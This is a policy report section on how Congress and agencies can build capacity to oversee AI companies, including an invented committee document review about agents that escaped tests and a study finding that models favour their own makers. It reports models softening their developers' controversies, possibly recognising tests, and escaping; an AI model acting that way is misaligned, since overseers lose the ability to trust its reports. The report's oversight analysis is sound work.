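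### Which measures help both speed and safety?

Vaintrob sorts individual measures by how they affect the speed and safety of government AI adoption. She thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the government should adopt AI faster or more slowly, because nobody controls how fast the whole federal government adopts it.

Hiring technical staff and modernising data systems help agencies adopt AI tools faster and avoid relying on faulty ones. Engineers can get a product working sooner and are also more likely to notice if it doesn't work. She puts faster procurement in this group too, but it seems to fit less well, because an agency under pressure to buy quickly may drop tests along with duplicate forms.

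Some measures mainly reduce risk. An agency could keep staff who can take over if an automated system fails, and the government could separate the officials who buy AI from those who regulate the companies selling it. Vaintrob warns that agencies abandon burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. She therefore favours a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow and don't depend on a particular technology.

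Other measures would mainly speed up adoption. Vaintrob proposes helping important agencies, such as NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, identify which parts of their work AI could do, and making sure they could get frontier models during a crisis. She doesn't favour general campaigns for more AI in government, because officials may respond by buying weak products or ignoring security.

If the government remains slow, she would also build up independent auditors who could act on its behalf or without its support, and create oversight institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands. Technical researchers would work directly with AI companies on safety. This is a reasonable fallback, but private auditors have no subpoena power unless a government grants it, and a foreign institution may struggle to get records from an American company.

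The other danger is rushed adoption after a crisis. To prepare for this, Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, along with tested tools and written procedures for installing them quickly. The teams would cost little until an agency needed them. Congress may already be getting a small version of this. Lau and colleagues report that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Industry contacts are useful in an emergency, though they may also be the people who have to account for the incident.

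### Rival plans for a stronger government

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight of frontier AI in June 2026. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISSI permanent, give it more money and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once the centre had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for testing before public release. The centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

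Khan objects that this removes the check when the centre is busiest. She suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would allow an extension first, then grant automatic permission. OpenAI's design avoids giving one government office control over what companies may release, and Khan accepts that this aim is legitimate. But for the worst dangers, publishing the test results and suing the company afterwards would come too late. A few days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

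Khan also worries that Congress might override state laws before federal rules are ready. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a single bill, but the centre might need years to develop its tests, and until then neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks ran into a similar delay, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were running.

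Another question is who should write the tests. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its measurements with AI companies and use data they supply. Khan thinks some of this is unavoidable, because the companies employ most of the experts, but she wants the centre to have the final say and publish its methods. She also questions OpenAI's plan for a new profession of private assessors. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she suggests, government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

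Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what the centre gets now. She expects the main difficulties to be paying experts and setting up secure computers, since running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap. The whole sum would pay for 400 people at $250,000 each, or 200 at $500,000, with nothing left for computers or offices. Legislators would get test results that don't depend on the companies' own reports. OpenAI and its large competitors would get a single set of national rules and protection from a slow regulator, but a start-up might find the required tests and audits an expensive obstacle just as it reached the frontier.

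The America First Policy Institute focuses more on staffing and purchasing. It wants Congress to put $50 million into the US Tech Force, a program the administration announced in December 2025 to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. The $50 million would cover a third of each salary, or an average of $50,000 a person. Another $100 million would pay for a Pentagon reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

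Agencies that can't match industry salaries would gain most from the Tech Force. The reserve is riskier for oversight. An engineer who spends 130 days a year in government and the rest at an AI company knows the newest systems, but she shouldn't investigate her own employer or its competitors. She would be more useful teaching officials to use the tools.

The institute also wants more money and legal authority for CAISI, partly to protect its work from changes of administration. Unlike most people who want stricter oversight, the institute hopes that better foresight will help the government remove unnecessary rules and win a race with other countries. Both camps would need much the same staff for the first few years, but they would later disagree about what those staff should do when a model failed a test.

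### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and hold the Senate 56 to 44. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) confirms the Senate result, which a late win in Alaska settled.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republican votes. On the latest count, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) reports that President Trump has threatened to use his veto but told Politico he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything".

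Congress can first use its control of spending. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISSI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately. It would do so in the bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and several science and other agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for that bill. CAISSI's $10 million is about 0.012% of that, and even $100 million would be about 0.12%.

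Congress can also add provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or government funding bills. Wiblin considers funding for CAISI the most obvious candidate. Members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to China to this year's defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. Congress could add a reporting duty or new hiring powers the same way. But leaders have to give up some additions to get others, and a provision that few members have read may contain mistakes.

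Congress can hold hearings without the president's help. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), a law firm's guide to the election results, notes that Democrats will control the committees and their subpoenas. Wiblin wants company staff to say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests. The last question is especially good because readers can't tell from a system card whether the company left tests out.

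Committees may compete for the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep the subject for themselves. A single panel could build up expertise and buy one set of tools. If several committees investigate instead, they could at least share their technologists and documents. Not every Democrat wants to spend the next two years on investigations. Senator-elect Adam Hamilton told CBS News, in *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026), that he didn't want to spend them "in trials".

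Congress also has more control over its own use of AI than over the rest of the government's. The House can change its rules by a majority vote when it meets in January, and Senate leaders can press the sergeant at arms to approve more tools. The president can't veto either. Congress could therefore start using AI for oversight in its own committees while it argued with the White House about CAISSI.

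### An illustrative case: 20 staff and 50,000 documents

Senator Ed Markey joked after the election that someone would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, and the replies could be even longer. For example, a House committee with 20 staff might receive 50,000 documents from an AI company about agents that escaped from tests. These figures and those that follow are invented.

The documents average four pages. At two minutes a page, reading everything would take about 6,700 hours, or more than eight weeks for all 20 people doing nothing else. The committee instead assigns seven of them: a lead investigator, a lawyer, a technologist and four reviewers. It has an approved AI tool that can work through a folder of files. (A Senate committee might have to upload the files in batches, because the Senate had approved no agents as of September.)

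| Step | Who does it | Time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the questions and what would count as failure | Lead investigator and lawyer | 2 days | Finish before anyone sees a result |
| Load the files | Technologist | 3 days | Look for gaps in the numbering and pages the software can't read |
| Try the tool on 200 documents | One reviewer | 27 hours | Mark the relevant ones before seeing the tool's choices |
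| Run the tool on everything | Technologist | 1 day | Save the instructions, answers and model version |
| Read the 3,000 documents the tool selects | Four reviewers | 400 hours | Record which ones are really relevant |
| Read 1,500 of the others, chosen at random | Four reviewers | 200 hours | Estimate how many relevant ones the tool missed |
| Approve each finding | Lead investigator and lawyer | As needed | Read the original and the messages around it |

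The reading takes 627 hours, or a little over five weeks if each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week. The other 13 staff can carry on with their work. The tool needn't cost much. At 500 words a page, the documents contain 100 million words, so one complete reading would cost $500 if the supplier charged $5 per million words.

Suppose 900 of the 3,000 selected documents are relevant, and the reviewers find three more in their random sample of 1,500 from the rest. The 47,000 unselected documents then probably contain about 94 relevant ones, so the tool found roughly 91 per cent of the relevant documents. Because this estimate is based on only three documents, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 275, which would mean the tool found between 77 and 98 per cent. That is good enough for choosing witnesses and writing questions, but not for stating that the company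 never discussed a particular danger.

The committee decided in advance that the search would fail if the tool appeared to have found less than 80 per cent of the relevant documents. If the reviewers had found 15 relevant documents in the random sample instead of three, the estimate would have dropped to 66 per cent, and the technologist would have had to rewrite the instructions and run the search again. The reviewers would then have needed a new random sample, because the technologist could have tailored the new instructions to the old sample.

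A single missed document could also count as a failure if it would have changed whom the committee called to testify. A quotation used in a letter or hearing would count if it didn't appear in the original document, as would confidential material leaving the approved system. In any of these cases, the lead investigator would stop using the tool until someone found the cause.

The committee should also run an ordinary keyword search on the same files and have the reviewers check the results. The AI should do better on messages like "it got out again last night", which may contain none of the keywords. If the AI finds little that the keyword search missed, the committee can use the search it already has and doesn't need to get AI approved.

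## Can an overseer rely on AI made by the companies it oversees?

A congressional committee investigating an AI company would probably search the company's documents with a tool that runs on an AI company's model, perhaps one made by the company under investigation. The committee's questions might reveal what it is looking for, and it might come to depend on the tool too much to risk upsetting the supplier. The model might give answers that favour its maker. The executive branch, which Congress is also supposed to check, might influence which tools the committee can get.

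### Cheap to start, expensive to leave

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Prices like these let an office try AI without asking for a budget, but the office can't tell from them what it will pay once its staff rely on the product.

Suppose a regulator with 1,000 users pays almost nothing for an AI tool for a year and then $30 a month for each user, or $360,000 a year. A competitor offers an equally good product for $300,000. If each person needs four hours to learn the new tool and an hour of staff time costs $60, switching would cost $240,000. At a saving of $60,000 a year, the regulator would take four years to recover that. It would also have to get security approval for the new tool. House offices, which spend most of their recorded AI money on ChatGPT, would face the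 same calculation on a smaller scale.

A supplier can also change a product while customers are using it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI was right to withdraw it, but users hadn't chosen either change. If fewer companies develop frontier AI in future, as Vaintrob expects, government customers will have less bargaining power. There is little direct evidence that AI suppliers have used their position to get gentler oversight, but a legislator who dropped a clause to keep her office's access to AI software would probably not say so.

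### What a supplier could learn

An investigator's questions can reveal her theory of the case. If an aide asks ChatGPT which of OpenAI's emails show that a particular manager knew about an escape before 9 July, OpenAI's computers receive the manager's name, the date and the suspicion. A question about a whistleblower's letter could reveal who wrote it.

Many government contracts forbid the supplier to keep any data, as Forethought notes. This protects an overseer's questions from curious employees and from hackers who break in later, but the supplier's machines still have to process the questions to answer them. The contract may also make exceptions, such as for text that a safety filter flags as possible misuse. An investigator asking about hacking or biological weapons could easily set off such a filter. Billing records can still show when a committee used the tool and how much.

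Customers also can't easily check that a supplier has deleted anything. In the dispute over the enzyme discovery, Anthropic said its biologists couldn't see users' conversations with Claude, but the Copenhagen biologist couldn't verify this. The simplest precaution is never to use a company's own model to investigate it.

### Do models go easy on their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down their own developers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 prompts included questions about whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were.

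Finke and Casper measured how much more favourably a company's models treated that company, after allowing for how mild each story was and how favourable each model was in general. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

| Company | Extra favour towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
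| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about it and as harsh as possible about all the others. On the five-point scale, xAI's bias is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14. In one of the most extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 discussed a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to sort out a bill, and advised the user to keep the subscription.

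An aide would be unlikely to notice the smaller biases in ordinary use. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, she would need about 750 answers about OpenAI and 750 about other companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting OpenAI's bias. She would need 45 of each to have the same chance of detecting xAI's.

The experiment can't show where the bias comes from. A company might have trained its models to protect the company, or caused the bias by accident, for example by training them on text its employees wrote. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might have developed the goal of protecting the company by itself. They see a tension in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which Claude should be even-handed on political topics but also careful about harming Anthropic's reputation.

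At all four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. That may be progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test. The test also involved discussing news, so a model might behave differently when asked to find every email that mentions an escape.

Results from other tests are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to AGI by 2035, and varied which company's name was attached to the post they were reading. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the company was OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when it was Google. The test used a single forecasting question whose answer had little bearing on a company's reputation, so these results don't contradict Finke and Casper's.

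*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that which company a model favors can depend on the identity it is given. Researchers added one line to each model's instructions, telling it either its true identity or that it was a competitor's model. The models associated "good" with the company behind the identity they were given, even when that company was fictional. An office that writes its own instructions could therefore test whether leaving out the model's name reduces the bias.

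A model's answers may also be biased towards the views of the person asking. An investigator who suspects a cover-up could get the answer that the documents support her, while the company's lawyer gets the opposite answer from the same model. Forethought thinks the current tests for this in government AI are inadequate and wants better ones. As a rough check, an aide can ask the same question twice, saying once that she thinks the company lied and once that she thinks it told the truth. If the conclusion changes, she should read the documents herself.

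### How persuasive is AI?

A biased model would matter more if it were also good at changing people's minds. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint first published in June 2026).

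In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversations did.

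| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

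The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

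In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect on a second donation decision.

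These participants were members of the public talking to an AI instructed to persuade them. An official using a tool meant to summarise a large amount of evidence is in a different position, and she may know far more about the subject. But she could also make a decision the same afternoon, before any effect faded. She could limit the risk by asking for three short findings, each with a page reference, instead of a long, fluent argument.

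### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest conflict so far between an AI supplier and a government customer involves Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down.

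In late February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The department began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. It argued that the government was misusing a national security law and violating the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its views. The administration defended the designation as a national security measure.

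In August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling its designation as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The other case concerned a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law covers what the company does, whatever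 its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. They said that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon.

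On 18 November the administration told the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision as of late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

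The Pentagon could cut Anthropic off from military work, and Anthropic could build limits into a product the military was already using. An oversight body could run into similar limits, for instance if a model refused to analyse the attack code in a company's incident report. The body's contract with its supplier should therefore state which restrictions apply and how much notice the supplier must give before changing them.

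The dispute could also make other suppliers more cautious about displeasing the administration. That would be bad for Congress, which needs those companies to answer its questions.

### Who has the better tools?

The designation doesn't stop House staff using Claude, because each chamber of Congress chooses its own tools. But on 20 November President Trump signed an order that could affect what AI companies tell Congress. It requires federal contractors to consult the White House about congressional inquiries and withhold communications the White House considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Companies that don't comply could lose their contracts and have future government work suspended.

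The White House says the order protects private companies from harassment and the executive branch from congressional overreach. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, which keeps White House deliberations confidential, but the courts don't treat it as absolute. AI companies that sell to the government are contractors, so the order presumably applies to them. If a committee asked one of them about escaped agents, the White House might see the questions before Congress saw any answers. The order seems to have this effect whether or not the committee uses AI, so better software wouldn't prevent it.

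The executive branch also sees some models up to 30 days early under the White House testing framework. But if capability doubles every four months, a 30-day lead gives it models only about 1.2 times as capable, while a 12-month wait for security approval leaves Congress with tools an eighth as capable as the latest ones. Congress could therefore close most of the gap by approving tools faster.

This calculation leaves out access to models with reduced safeguards, which can do things that no commercial version will do. Only the executive branch's testers currently get these models, and the staff of its main testing centre now reportedly answer to the White House. Congress could require that GAO get the same versions at the same time, but GAO would need secure computers and staff with security clearances to use them.

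### Haven't regulators always used these products?

One view is that an AI model is just another office tool, and that ordinary contracts and confidentiality laws can deal with the risks. Few people think officials are unfit to regulate Microsoft because they write their reports in Word, or unfit to regulate telecoms networks because they make calls on them.

The comparison works fairly well for the exposure of confidential information, because a company that hosts a regulator's email already holds more of the regulator's secrets than most chatbot conversations contain. It also works for dependence, although a government that has struggled to leave one software supplier has reason to worry about depending on another.

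AI that helps an overseer form a judgement is more like a search engine than like Word, because it selects what the overseer sees. Finke and Casper found that several companies' chatbots do something close to softening complaints about their own makers, which Word doesn't do for Microsoft. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to enforce, because there is no single correct way to summarise a scandal.

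### What the remedies cost

No remedy deals with all of these problems:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Using several suppliers | More licences and security approvals | Mistakes that the models share; more companies see the questions |
| Running an open-weight model on the body's own machines | Computers, engineers and some loss of capability | Any bias in the model |
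| Separating those who buy AI from those who regulate it | Two teams of scarce specialists | The regulators may still use the same products |
| Testing independently before use | Staff time, again after every update | Exposure, and the supplier's power to withdraw |
| Building tools publicly | Engineers' salaries every year | The model inside may still come from a company |

Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers either use AI from more than one company for politically sensitive work or use none. In the earlier example of a committee with 50,000 documents, running a second model would add about $500. Getting it approved is slow, so an office should have two suppliers in place before an investigation starts. If the office uses a competitor's model to investigate a company, it should remember that the competitor would benefit from a damaging report.

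An open-weight model running on the committee's own computers almost completely solves the exposure problem, because the committee's questions stay on those computers. The developer can't change or withdraw the committee's copy, so the committee can repeat a search years later. Suitable computers could cost several hundred thousand dollars, and someone has to maintain them.

The best open models are also less capable than the best closed ones. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind on average, but that estimate is now a year old and the gap changes with each release. At a four-month doubling time, three months amounts to a factor of 1.7, which may not matter much for a document search. Bias is a bigger concern, because DeepSeek, whose models are open, had the second-highest score in Finke and Casper's test. A committee investigating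 Chinese access to American chips would have good reason to choose a different model.

Separating buyers from regulators is easy in principle. A regulator is less likely to go easy on a company if someone else negotiates the discount. In the Anthropic dispute, this separation would have meant that the officials arguing with the company over contract terms didn't also decide whether it was a security risk. The former officials' complaint suggests why this could help, although the final decision might have been the same.

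An office could test a model independently by swapping the companies' names in a few hundred of its own documents and checking whether the model's assessments change. This would take a technologist perhaps two weeks. A model might still behave differently if it recognised the test, and the office would have to repeat it whenever the supplier released a new version.

Public bodies can also build their own tools, as the British government and the European Central Bank have done. A team of five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year. If the tool worked with any of several models, an agency could switch suppliers without retraining its staff.

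The branch that employs the engineers matters. If the executive branch built a search tool for Congress, it could delay updates or see who was using the tool. GAO's science and technology team, which already works for Congress, would be a safer choice.
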